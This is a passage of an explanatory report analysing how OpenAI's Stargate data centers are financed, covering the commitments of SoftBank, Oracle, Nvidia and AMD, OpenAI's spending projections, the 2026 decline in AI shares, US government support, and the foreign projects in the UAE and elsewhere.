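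Analysts disagree about whether SoftBank can carry this much debt. The rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for SoftBank's credit to negative in March. It estimated that OpenAI would make up about 30% of SoftBank's portfolio after a further $30 billion investment, roughly the same share as the chip designer Arm. Jay Ritter, an emeritus professor of finance, told CNBC that buying SoftBank shares was to some extent a leveraged bet on OpenAI. Richard Kaye, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Comgest, considered the debt sustainable because SoftBank's borrowing was less than 25% of the value of shares it could readily sell. He argued that SoftBank would take a one-time loss if OpenAI disappointed, but would not run out of cash.

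Kaye's argument works best if SoftBank's other holdings keep their value when OpenAI's falls. If the 25% counts the OpenAI shares, losing all of them would raise the ratio to about 36%. If Arm's value also halved, the ratio would rise to about 45%. SoftBank would probably still be solvent, but it would find new loans harder to get. Some of its existing borrowing also depends directly on OpenAI. Singh describes a $10 billion loan with lender safeguards tied to SoftBank's OpenAI shares.

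### Oracle's $300 billion contract

The largest single commitment behind Stargate is OpenAI's contract with Oracle. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years, starting in 2027. That is about $60 billion a year, roughly twice the "more than $30 billion" a year that people had linked to the companies' 4.5-gigawatt agreement that summer. The lower figure may describe an early year, before all the sites are running.

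Oracle's accounts are consistent with the larger number. Its customers have contracted to pay it $664 billion in the future, and about 45% of that, or about $299 billion, depends on OpenAI (Dubitsky, 2026, *AI Patient Zero*).

Oracle has to spend money before it can earn it back. It had $125.3 billion of debt, and its capital spending reached $28.5 billion in the first quarter of its current financial year, more than its operations brought in. That left its cash flow for the quarter at negative $5.4 billion, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). Oracle has also signed $288 billion of data center leases that have not yet started. It said in a December 2025 filing that such leases run for 15 to 19 years. OpenAI has committed to only about five years, so Oracle must persuade it to renew or find other customers for the remaining decade or more.

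Dubitsky, a persistent critic of Oracle's credit ratings, calculates that Oracle's obligations are 9.3 times its annual earnings, when an investment-grade company's should be closer to three times. He argues that OpenAI is in effect renting Oracle's credit rating. That description is fair, since lenders turned OpenAI down when it tried to build data centers itself. The 9.3 ratio is harder to interpret, because it presumably counts commitments for buildings still under construction, while the earnings don't yet include what OpenAI will pay to use them. If OpenAI pays on time, the ratio will fall considerably.

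### Loans for the buildings

Developers pay for the buildings mostly through project finance, in which a separate company owns each site, borrows to build it and repays the loan from the rent. The lenders usually have a claim on that site alone, so they want a long lease with a tenant that has good credit. Oracle is that tenant in New Mexico and at most of the Texas and Midwestern sites.

JPMorgan's $2.3 billion loan for the Abilene site was early and fairly small. In the fall of 2025, according to Bloomberg, banks arranged about $38 billion for Vantage's sites in Shackelford County and Port Washington, and about $18 billion for Project Jupiter in New Mexico. These loans come to between $8 billion and $12 billion per gigawatt of whole-site capacity. Epoch AI's figures imply construction costs of about $9 billion per gigawatt on that measure, so the loans seem to cover the buildings and their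 electrical equipment but not the chips, which Oracle has to fund separately.

Blue Owl, the investment firm that part-owns Abilene, had been one of Oracle's main sources of outside equity. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not back the $10 billion site in Saline Township, Michigan, after lenders pressed for stricter terms because of Oracle's growing debt. Oracle denied there was trouble and said the developer, Related Digital, had chosen a different equity partner. Builders had reached the foundations by April 2026, so Related Digital must have found money elsewhere. The reported demands suggest that some lenders were already worried about Oracle's credit ten months before AI shares fell.

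### What the chip suppliers contribute

Nvidia and AMD have both helped OpenAI pay for their products, which is known as vendor financing. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a nonbinding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the company installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

That would have been $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia later estimated in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that 4.25 gigawatts would bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia would have returned between a fifth and just over a quarter of the price to OpenAI in exchange for shares. The letter never became a contract for the full sum. Instead, Nvidia took a $30 billion stake in OpenAI in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

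In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of graphics chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in that market. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price rises, and the last stage requires a price of $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth about $96 billion. The warrants work like a discount on the chips at the expense of AMD's other shareholders, and the discount shrinks when AMD's share price falls.

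Nvidia's biggest commitment so far is a guarantee for the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio. Lenders wanted to rely on Nvidia's credit rating because OpenAI has no investment-grade rating of its own, as Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*. OpenAI had earlier suggested federal guarantees for similar borrowing. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee up to $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 5%. Three weeks later, Nvidia capped the guarantee at $105 billion for 4.25 gigawatts of IT power, about half the campus.

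In return, Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for that half. It also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy (Nvidia, 2026). A separate arrangement to finance OpenAI's chip purchases could reach $350 billion for the whole campus, according to Dina. Nvidia would help arrange that financing but would not guarantee it.

### Is the financing circular?

Critics object that Nvidia is helping to create the demand for its own chips, a charge Hong (2026) sets out in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. Nvidia invests in a customer or guarantees its debts, the customer buys chips, and Nvidia records the sale as revenue. Higher revenue supports Nvidia's share price, which makes the next investment easier. If the customer never earns enough from its own customers, Nvidia loses sales and the value of its investment at once. The Ohio deal was likely to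 revive fears of a "circular" bubble, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

Nvidia rejects the charge in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." It argues that AI developers have strong customer demand but are growing too fast to have the long credit history lenders want. On this view, Nvidia is securing land and power the same way it secures memory chips. If OpenAI left the Ohio site, another company could rent it.

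The reply leaves open where OpenAI will get the money for the lease. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier, and its adjusted operating margin was −109%, according to 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. Costs on that measure were therefore about $20.9 billion, and revenue covered 48% of them. OpenAI had to fund the rest from money it had raised, some of it from suppliers such as Nvidia, whose $30 billion stake equals about a quarter of the March funding round.

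Demand for OpenAI's products is real, but its revenue does not yet cover the cost of the computing power it uses, let alone what it has ordered. Vendor financing, in which suppliers help fund their customers' purchases, is reasonable if revenue keeps growing quickly. If growth stops, the suppliers will have made sales early to customers who could not afford them, and they will share in the losses.

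Some evidence supports Nvidia's claim that another tenant could take over the Ohio site. When OpenAI decided not to expand at Abilene, Microsoft soon agreed to take the adjacent 900 megawatts. But compute was scarce at the time. OpenAI is most likely to default when demand is weak across the industry, and it would then be hard to find a tenant for 4.25 gigawatts.

### One gigawatt, worked through

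Oracle's contract gives a rough price for a year of compute, assuming that the $300 billion pays for the 4.5 gigawatts and that OpenAI spreads it evenly over five years:

- $300 billion ÷ 5 years = $60 billion a year
- $60 billion ÷ 4.5 GW ≈ $13.3 billion a year for each gigawatt of IT power

Epoch AI estimated a large cloud company's yearly cost at $8.5 billion, or $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years. With yearly revenue of $13.3 billion, Oracle would make a good profit if its chips last longer, but almost nothing if they need replacing after three years. Its margin is probably thinner than these figures imply, because it pays more to borrow than Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

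Each gigawatt costs OpenAI $13.3 billion a year, and it also has to cover staff, marketing and other costs. OpenAI has not published the share of its revenue it can spend on compute, but if we assume half, each gigawatt requires about $27 billion of revenue a year. Its current annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion would then pay for less than 2 gigawatts. The Oracle contract alone would require $120 billion a year, though OpenAI doesn't need that much yet because most of Oracle's new sites will not be complete until late 2028.

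Suppose OpenAI stops paying two years after Oracle opens a gigawatt of computing capacity. Oracle has received about $27 billion by then and loses the remaining $40 billion. It owns the servers and networking equipment, which cost about $26 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. If Oracle spreads that cost evenly over five years, it still has $15.6 billion to recover. It also owes the developer rent for another 13 to 17 years. Oracle can sell the computing power to someone else, but only at the market price at the time.

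If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle's shareholders would bear the loss first. Its bondholders would lose money if the loss were large enough to make Oracle default. The developer and its banks are better protected, because Oracle owes rent whether or not OpenAI pays. They lose only if Oracle also stops paying and the building is worth less than the loan.

The order is different in Ohio, where OpenAI will rent directly from SB Energy. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's obligation begins only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and, if it can't, try to sell. Nvidia then pays the remaining shortfall, up to $105 billion. OpenAI must repay Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

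Nvidia says the guarantee supports "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as the value of the site, so Dina goes a little too far in concluding that it covers the buildings' value but not OpenAI's rent. The guarantee's limit is about $25 billion per gigawatt of IT power, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate for construction, so lenders financing the buildings have a lot of protection. Nvidia's exposure should fall as OpenAI pays its rent over the 20 years.

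SB Energy's owners and lenders would bear any loss above Nvidia's limit. The owners include SoftBank, OpenAI and Nvidia (Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, 2026). Lenders who finance the chips would be in a weaker position because chips lose value much faster than buildings and Nvidia's guarantee does not appear to cover them. The chips also cost more than the buildings. Nvidia puts total spending at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, according to Hong, well above Epoch AI's $38 billion for a gigawatt of IT power.

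### From $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

OpenAI has changed its overall spending figure several times. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He expected annualized revenue (revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year) to pass $20 billion by the end of that year. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a spending target of about $600 billion by 2030. The projection had risen to $750 billion by July, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). An OpenAI presentation from the same month put it at $856 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

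The figures cover different periods, so the table also gives a yearly average, counting "by 2030" as the five years from 2026.

| Date | Planned spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion over eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion by 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 (press report) | $750 billion by 2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026 (OpenAI presentation) | $856 billion, 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

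The press treated the February figure as a retreat. Five months later, OpenAI was planning to spend at almost the same yearly rate as in Altman's original statement. Stan points out that part of the increase since February may be a matter of definition, because the latest figure includes "infrastructure" and the earlier one was described only as compute.

In the July presentation, OpenAI projected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a constant rate of about 77% a year, it would total roughly $760 billion over the five years, less than the planned spending on compute and infrastructure alone. OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion of cash over the period, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. Its cash needs could fall while its spending plans grew because partners such as Oracle and SB Energy pay much of the construction cost up front.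 The improvement in OpenAI's finances therefore comes partly from shifting risk to those partners.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. One reason was the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, and two flat months are weak evidence about 2030. But even a brief pause matters, because the plan requires revenue to grow by about 5% a month.

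OpenAI has enough money for now. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Subtracting this year's $45 billion from the July projection leaves $233 billion for 2027 to 2030, so even if OpenAI can spend all of the $130 billion, it will need about $100 billion more. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round by $10 billion, to about a fifth of that shortfall, after some investors reduced their commitments. By December it had still not filled the round.

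### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on October 6, 2026. On November 5, the second straight day of heavy selling, the largest companies on the exchange were heading for a combined one-day loss of more than $2 trillion, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller companies to raise money. AMD fell 15% that day and Nvidia 9%. CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's cloud suppliers, fell 12%, and the cost of insuring its debt rose to a record.

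UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American data center capacity due in 2028 at risk. Most Stargate sites are due that year.

Oracle's problems began before the elections. S&P cut its rating to BBB-, one step above junk, in July, and by late September its difficulties had revived worries about data center debt in general, as Peck (2026) reported in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*. Oracle's shares fell 47% between January and the start of December, according to 中财网. They fell another 7.8% on December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue.

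On the same day, the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years reached a record 384.87 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. At that price, protecting $10 million of debt costs about $385,000 a year. The price had been around 300 basis points on November 12, according to Dubitsky. If bondholders would recover 40% of their money in a default, which is the usual assumption, the new price implies a default risk of about 6.4% a year (3.85 ÷ 0.6), or roughly 27% over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge for the uncertainty they take on.

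Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%. If Oracle had to borrow at that rate to buy the $26 billion of servers and networking for one more gigawatt, the interest alone would be $2.2 billion a year, about a sixth of what OpenAI would pay for that gigawatt. Another downgrade would make borrowing even harder, because many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds.

Some of Oracle's lenders have already lost money on paper. The $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter has traded at about 90 cents on the dollar, according to Dubitsky, a loss of about $1.8 billion across the whole loan. Banks often plan to sell such loans to other investors, but at that price they must either accept a loss or keep the loans and have less room to finance the next site. Bondholders are also suing Oracle, claiming that it hid its dependence on OpenAI, and a Manhattan judge has refused to dismiss the case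 (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*).

SoftBank's main danger is a lower valuation for OpenAI. SoftBank values its stake at $99.6 billion, about $35 billion more than it paid, so each 10% cut in OpenAI's valuation would reduce the stake's value by almost $10 billion. OpenAI has already lowered the valuation it is seeking in its current round, according to Forlini. The weak market also makes it harder for SB Energy to go public.

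The known losses so far have come from falling market prices, not missed payments. Oracle expects its cash flow to turn positive in the second half of its 2028 financial year, between December 2027 and May 2028. Only some of the new buildings will be running by then, so Oracle must keep borrowing for at least another year and depends on OpenAI to start paying for each building as soon as it opens.

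## What did the US government contribute?

The federal government gave Stargate a presidential launch and, in 2026, land and government-controlled electricity for the campus in Ohio. As of December 2026, it had made no publicly known grant, loan or equity investment in the joint venture or in OpenAI. Most of the remaining help came from policies that apply to any large data center, so Stargate as a whole was not a case of the state backing one company. The Ohio campus comes closer to that, because a cabinet member helped decide who would get electricity that several developers wanted.

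| Form of help | What it provided | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential launch (January 2025) | Publicity and political support | Stargate's partners |
| National energy emergency (January 2025) | Faster federal approval of energy projects | All energy developers |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Recommendations on permits, land and the grid | The whole industry |
| Permitting order (July 2025) | Shorter federal reviews | Any large data center project |
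| Federal land | Sites owned by the Energy Department | Technology companies in general, but SB Energy in Ohio |
| Government-controlled power in Ohio | 9.2 GW of planned gas generation | The campus that OpenAI has leased |
| Energy policy | Loans to power companies, faster grid connections | Power companies and all large electricity users |
| Federal tax rules | Immediate deduction of equipment costs | Any company with enough taxable profit |
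| State and local tax relief | Property and sales tax exemptions | Individual projects, including rivals' |

### Permits, energy and federal taxes

The emergency declarations Trump offered at the launch led to little that was specific to Stargate. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before, telling federal agencies to speed up energy projects of many kinds. Trump told a reporter he wouldn't rescind President Biden's order opening federal land to data centers, but he revoked it six months later, on July 23, 2025. In his replacement order, he kept the idea of using federal land and told agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million. Stargate's sites easily qualify, and so would almost any site a rival frontier developer might build.

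The same order directed the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans and loan guarantees. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended faster permits and a larger grid for the whole industry but provided no funding. Neither document prompted the Abilene project, because Crusoe had begun work there on private land more than a year earlier.

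Energy policy has mostly helped power companies. The Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future* lists a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, $1.52 billion to restart a nuclear plant in Michigan and $1 billion to restart another in Pennsylvania. None of these borrowers is a Stargate partner, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the Pennsylvania plant's electricity. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the federal grid regulator to consider quicker connections for large electricity users. In return, the administration wants technology companies to supply or buy their own power and pay for the grid upgrades they need.

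The most valuable federal tax rule for data centers is probably the one Congress restored in July 2025, which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it. A gigawatt of IT power requires $26 billion of servers and networking. At the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting that amount would cut the owner's tax bill by about $5.5 billion in the first year, rather than over several years. The owner needs large taxable profits to use the deduction right away. OpenAI makes losses, so it benefits at most indirectly, through lower prices from Oracle. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have far more profit to deduct from, so the rule probably helps OpenAI's rivals more than it helps OpenAI.

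### Land and power in Ohio

The federal role is much larger at PORTS-Pike. The former uranium plant was on a 2025 list of 16 federal sites to which the government could invite technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) said it was leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, but it did not name OpenAI or any other AI developer as the user. The campus also extends onto private land, according to *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026), published after SB Energy applied to the state for a permit.

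Along with the lease, SB Energy agreed to pay for faster cleanup of the site and for $4.2 billion of new transmission equipment, which it will build with the local utility, AEP Ohio. The Department of Energy said that SB Energy would pay for the power infrastructure even if it used less electricity than planned. Without knowing the rent and the cost of the cleanup, it is impossible to say whether the land came at a discount.

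The power plant is more unusual. Under a trade agreement with the United States, Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt, roughly a tenth of the cost of a gigawatt data center. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reported in July that the US government controls the power, even though the money is Japanese, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in deciding who would get it. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the site. OpenAI signed its lease the following month.

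If Lutnick chose OpenAI over the others, the government allocated one of the scarcest inputs in AI to a single developer. But SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, had its own reasons to prefer OpenAI, which was also among the companies most interested in the site. The other companies may also have declined the terms.

The size of any subsidy is also unclear. OpenAI will presumably pay for its electricity, directly or through its lease, so the benefit would be a lower price or an earlier connection than it could get elsewhere. Neither is certain until the plant is built. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) reports that analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise in the project.

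Industrial policy means that a government steers investment toward chosen industries or companies. The administration has an industrial policy for AI data centers, which benefits Stargate and its competitors. In Ohio the administration also chose the land, developer and power source for one project. Federal officials have kept promoting that project since OpenAI became its tenant. In October 2026 Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, went to Cincinnati to publicize it (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

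### State and local tax relief

Abilene's local governments were supporting the site before Trump took office. The Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's economic development agency, announced Crusoe's 998,000-square-foot project as an expansion of existing agreements with the landowner, Lancium. That area matches the first two of Ellison's half-million-square-foot buildings.

The city and Taylor County reportedly agreed to waive 85% of their property taxes on the project for ten years. If their combined tax rate were 1%, a figure chosen for simplicity, the owners of $10 billion of taxable property would owe $15 million a year instead of $100 million. The saving should shrink over time as the chips lose value. Texas law does not allow school districts to join such abatements, so the owners still owe school taxes.

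The state's sales tax exemption could be worth more at the start. Texas waives its 6.25% sales tax on equipment for any large data center that meets its investment and job requirements. By Epoch AI's estimates, the servers and networking for Abilene's 824 megawatts of IT power cost about $21.4 billion. If all of it qualifies, the exemption would save about $1.3 billion.

The proposed deal in Ohio is larger and easier to quantify. A term sheet from Pike County (2026) names OpenAI as the tenant of up to 17 buildings. Each building would be exempt from all real property tax for 15 years, and SB Energy would make fixed payments instead:

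- Early payments, due even if no building is operating: $10 million + $40 million + $50 million + $20 million = $120 million
- Annual payments: about $5.41 million × 17 buildings × 15 years ≈ $1.38 billion
- Total: $1.5 billion, or an average of $100 million a year

The tax that the county would forgo depends on the tax rate and on how much of the construction cost the county counts as taxable property. Epoch AI estimates that construction costs $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so 8 gigawatts would cost about $96 billion. If a third of that were taxable real property and the effective tax rate were 1%, the normal tax would be $320 million a year. The exemption would then save SB Energy about $220 million a year after its payments, or $3.3 billion over 15 years.

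SB Energy would also pay $300 million in three installments if a new port authority exempts its construction materials from sales tax. Pike County is seeking another $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion as a guaranteed minimum in place of local sales taxes, but the conditions depend on talks with the state.

None of this is binding, and the county still has to negotiate a final agreement. County commissioners approved the term sheet on November 18, 2026, hours after officials finalized it at 1:30 a.m. (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). Tax relief of this kind is common in the industry, and Amazon, Google and Meta have received long property tax exemptions elsewhere in Ohio. Local officials usually want the jobs and payments, whichever company rents the buildings.

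### The "backstop" episode

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked for help that would have involved much more public money. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, to propose extending the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. The credit was worth 35% of qualifying investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). At a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the credit would be worth up to $13.3 billion per gigawatt. If the whole $500 billion pledge qualified, taxpayers would cover $175 billion.

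The credit would also have been open to OpenAI's competitors. Lehane justified it by citing competition with China, which added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. He also requested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of materials and grid equipment, not for OpenAI's own data centers.

On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, went further, raising the possibility at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". A backstop is a promise to cover a debt if the borrower can't. With one in place, lenders would charge less interest, and taxpayers would bear much of the risk that OpenAI's revenue would fall short.

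Friar soon withdrew the suggestion, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). She said she had meant the private sector and government "playing their part" in building industrial capacity (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). This explanation is hard to reconcile with her original words, which were about guaranteeing finance.

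David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied on November 6 that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier developers: "If one fails, others will take its place." Asianet Newsable reports that he offered easier permitting and more power generation instead. The next day, unnamed officials said the administration was not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Sacks's reasoning depends on the country having several frontier developers. If most of them dropped out, a future administration would find it harder to let a survivor fail.

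The controversy drew attention back to Lehane's letter. On November 18 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House asking about any plans to support OpenAI with taxpayer money. In the letter, which is on the Senate Banking Committee's website, she objected that Congress had created the tax credit to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. Congress does not appear to have extended it to data centers since then.

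By the summer of 2026, the discussion had moved from guarantees to ownership. In June, the administration was reportedly in talks to take a stake in OpenAI, with no details settled (Chen, 2026, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% (cited in BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*), worth about $43 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman reportedly wanted other leading AI companies to give the government the same share (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

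Under this proposal, the government would receive shares without giving OpenAI public money. But it would then profit if OpenAI succeeded and lose if it failed, which could make a rescue more likely. Bailouts and government stakes were still under debate at the start of November 2026, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in a conservative magazine that opposes such stakes.

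### What is a presidential endorsement worth?

A president's support can be valuable even if no money comes with it. Lenders may expect fewer problems with permits, or suspect the government would not let a national project collapse. Regulators may give the project priority. Foreign governments may see the project as a way to improve relations with Washington, especially if they need American export licenses for chips, as the UAE did. According to Gardizy and colleagues, AI companies were increasingly attracted to very large projects with government support or guaranteed power.

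At Stargate's launch, Ellison told Trump that the project would "simply be impossible" without him, and Son said the partners would not have decided to go ahead if Trump had lost the election. Seconds later, Ellison said the first data centers were already under construction. The partners also had good reason to flatter a new president, so their praise is weak evidence that he changed their plans.

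The opposing view is that Trump endorsed a private plan that was already under way at Abilene with local government support. After the launch, lenders still refused to finance data centers for OpenAI directly, and they wanted Nvidia's guarantee even for a campus on federal land. Lenders who expected a federal rescue would have had much less need for that guarantee.

This evidence fits Abilene best. In Ohio the government went well beyond endorsement, supplying land and arranging funding for power before OpenAI signed. Trump's support may also have helped in ways that are hard to observe, for example by encouraging SoftBank to commit more money sooner.

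Researchers could measure the effect by comparing interest rates on Stargate loans with rates on loans for similar data centers, matched by tenant, lease length and date. A difference of half a percentage point on the $38 billion that banks arranged for the sites in Shackelford County and Port Washington would amount to $190 million a year. If lenders had been counting on a bailout, the debt of companies that depend on OpenAI should also have lost more value than other AI companies' debt after Sacks ruled one out.

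Permit records could show whether agencies approved Stargate sites faster than comparable sites for Amazon, Google or Meta. For Ohio, the most useful evidence would be the Commerce Department's records of how it decided who would get the power. If Anthropic, Microsoft and Google could have had the site on the same terms, OpenAI won a competition the government ran. If Lutnick promised the power to OpenAI before speaking to the other three companies, the government was backing one developer against its rivals.

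## What became of the Stargate projects in the UAE, Norway and elsewhere?

OpenAI also gave the Stargate name to projects in other countries, but none of them is known to be supplying it with compute yet. The largest, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, is under construction, but by mid-November 2026 its partners had not announced the opening of the first 200 megawatts. Microsoft has taken the capacity that OpenAI wanted in Norway, and OpenAI has paused its British project.

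### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025 OpenAI launched a program called OpenAI for Countries to help governments build AI data centers on their own territory. It also offered each partner a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and a start-up fund that OpenAI and local investors would pay into (OpenAI, 2025). In return, the partner country would invest in expanding Stargate, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase and promised to coordinate them with the US government.

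Governments are attracted mainly by what the industry calls sovereign AI. With a data center at home, a hospital or ministry can use ChatGPT without sending its records abroad, and local law applies to the data. The host country gets much less control over the model, because OpenAI still decides which versions to offer and an American operator must follow US export rules wherever its machines are.

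OpenAI did not say at the launch who would own the data centers. In the main projects since then, a local company or a specialist developer was to own the buildings and OpenAI was to use some or all of the capacity, much as in the United States. But most of the foreign projects began with a memorandum or letter of intent, which either side can abandon with little penalty, while the American sites are backed by long leases or Oracle's contract.

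### The Abu Dhabi campus

The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. On May 15, 2025, Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a planned 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), nuclear, solar and gas power would supply the campus, and American cloud companies could use it to serve nearly half the world's population.

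OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of that campus, a week later. Not all of the 5 gigawatts that press reports often attach to its name are for OpenAI. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, is building it. G42's data center company, Khazna, is the developer. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the site, Nvidia is to supply its GB300 systems, and Cisco is to provide networking and security, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). SoftBank is also a partner.

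OpenAI therefore has a larger role on paper than at Abilene, where Oracle runs the machines and OpenAI rents them. The partners have not published the terms, including how much of the gigawatt OpenAI has promised to pay for and for how long, so it is hard to tell how much of the site OpenAI will control.

The Abu Dhabi project's $30 billion budget is at the low end of the usual range for a gigawatt of capacity. At Abilene's number of chips per megawatt, the first 200 megawatts would hold about 97,000 chips if that capacity is IT power alone, or about 67,000 if it covers the whole site. This would add usefully to OpenAI's compute, but would be no more than a quarter of Abilene.

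Stargate UAE's opening date has slipped at least slightly. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, a promotional article, said the first 200 megawatts would open in the third quarter of 2026 and, citing G42, that the full gigawatt would take three years. By June the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On November 17 the first phase was still "supposed to be live this year", according to a press release carried in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026).

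The deal also committed the UAE to investing in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes "dual investments", with Emirati money going into American Stargate sites as well as the Abu Dhabi cluster. Under the general commitment, set out in a May 2025 White House fact sheet, the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. One gigawatt would cost roughly $30 billion to $40 billion. The amount that has gone to sites OpenAI uses is not public.

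### Chips by license

American companies have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE since 2023, when the Biden administration extended its China export controls to countries through which chips might reach Chinese buyers. The campus can therefore grow only as fast as the US Commerce Department approves chip exports.

In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would get the rest for their own data centers in the country. With as many chips per gigawatt as Abilene, the full 5-gigawatt campus would need between 1.7 million and 2.4 million chips, or about three to five years of the full quota.

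The licenses came later and covered far fewer chips:

- In September 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Microsoft to send the UAE GB300 chips with the combined performance of 60,400 Nvidia A100s, an older model. Microsoft disclosed this license in November.
- In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the department had approved several billion dollars of Nvidia sales for American companies' projects in the UAE. G42 was not a recipient. The approval followed Emirati plans for investment of equal value in the United States.
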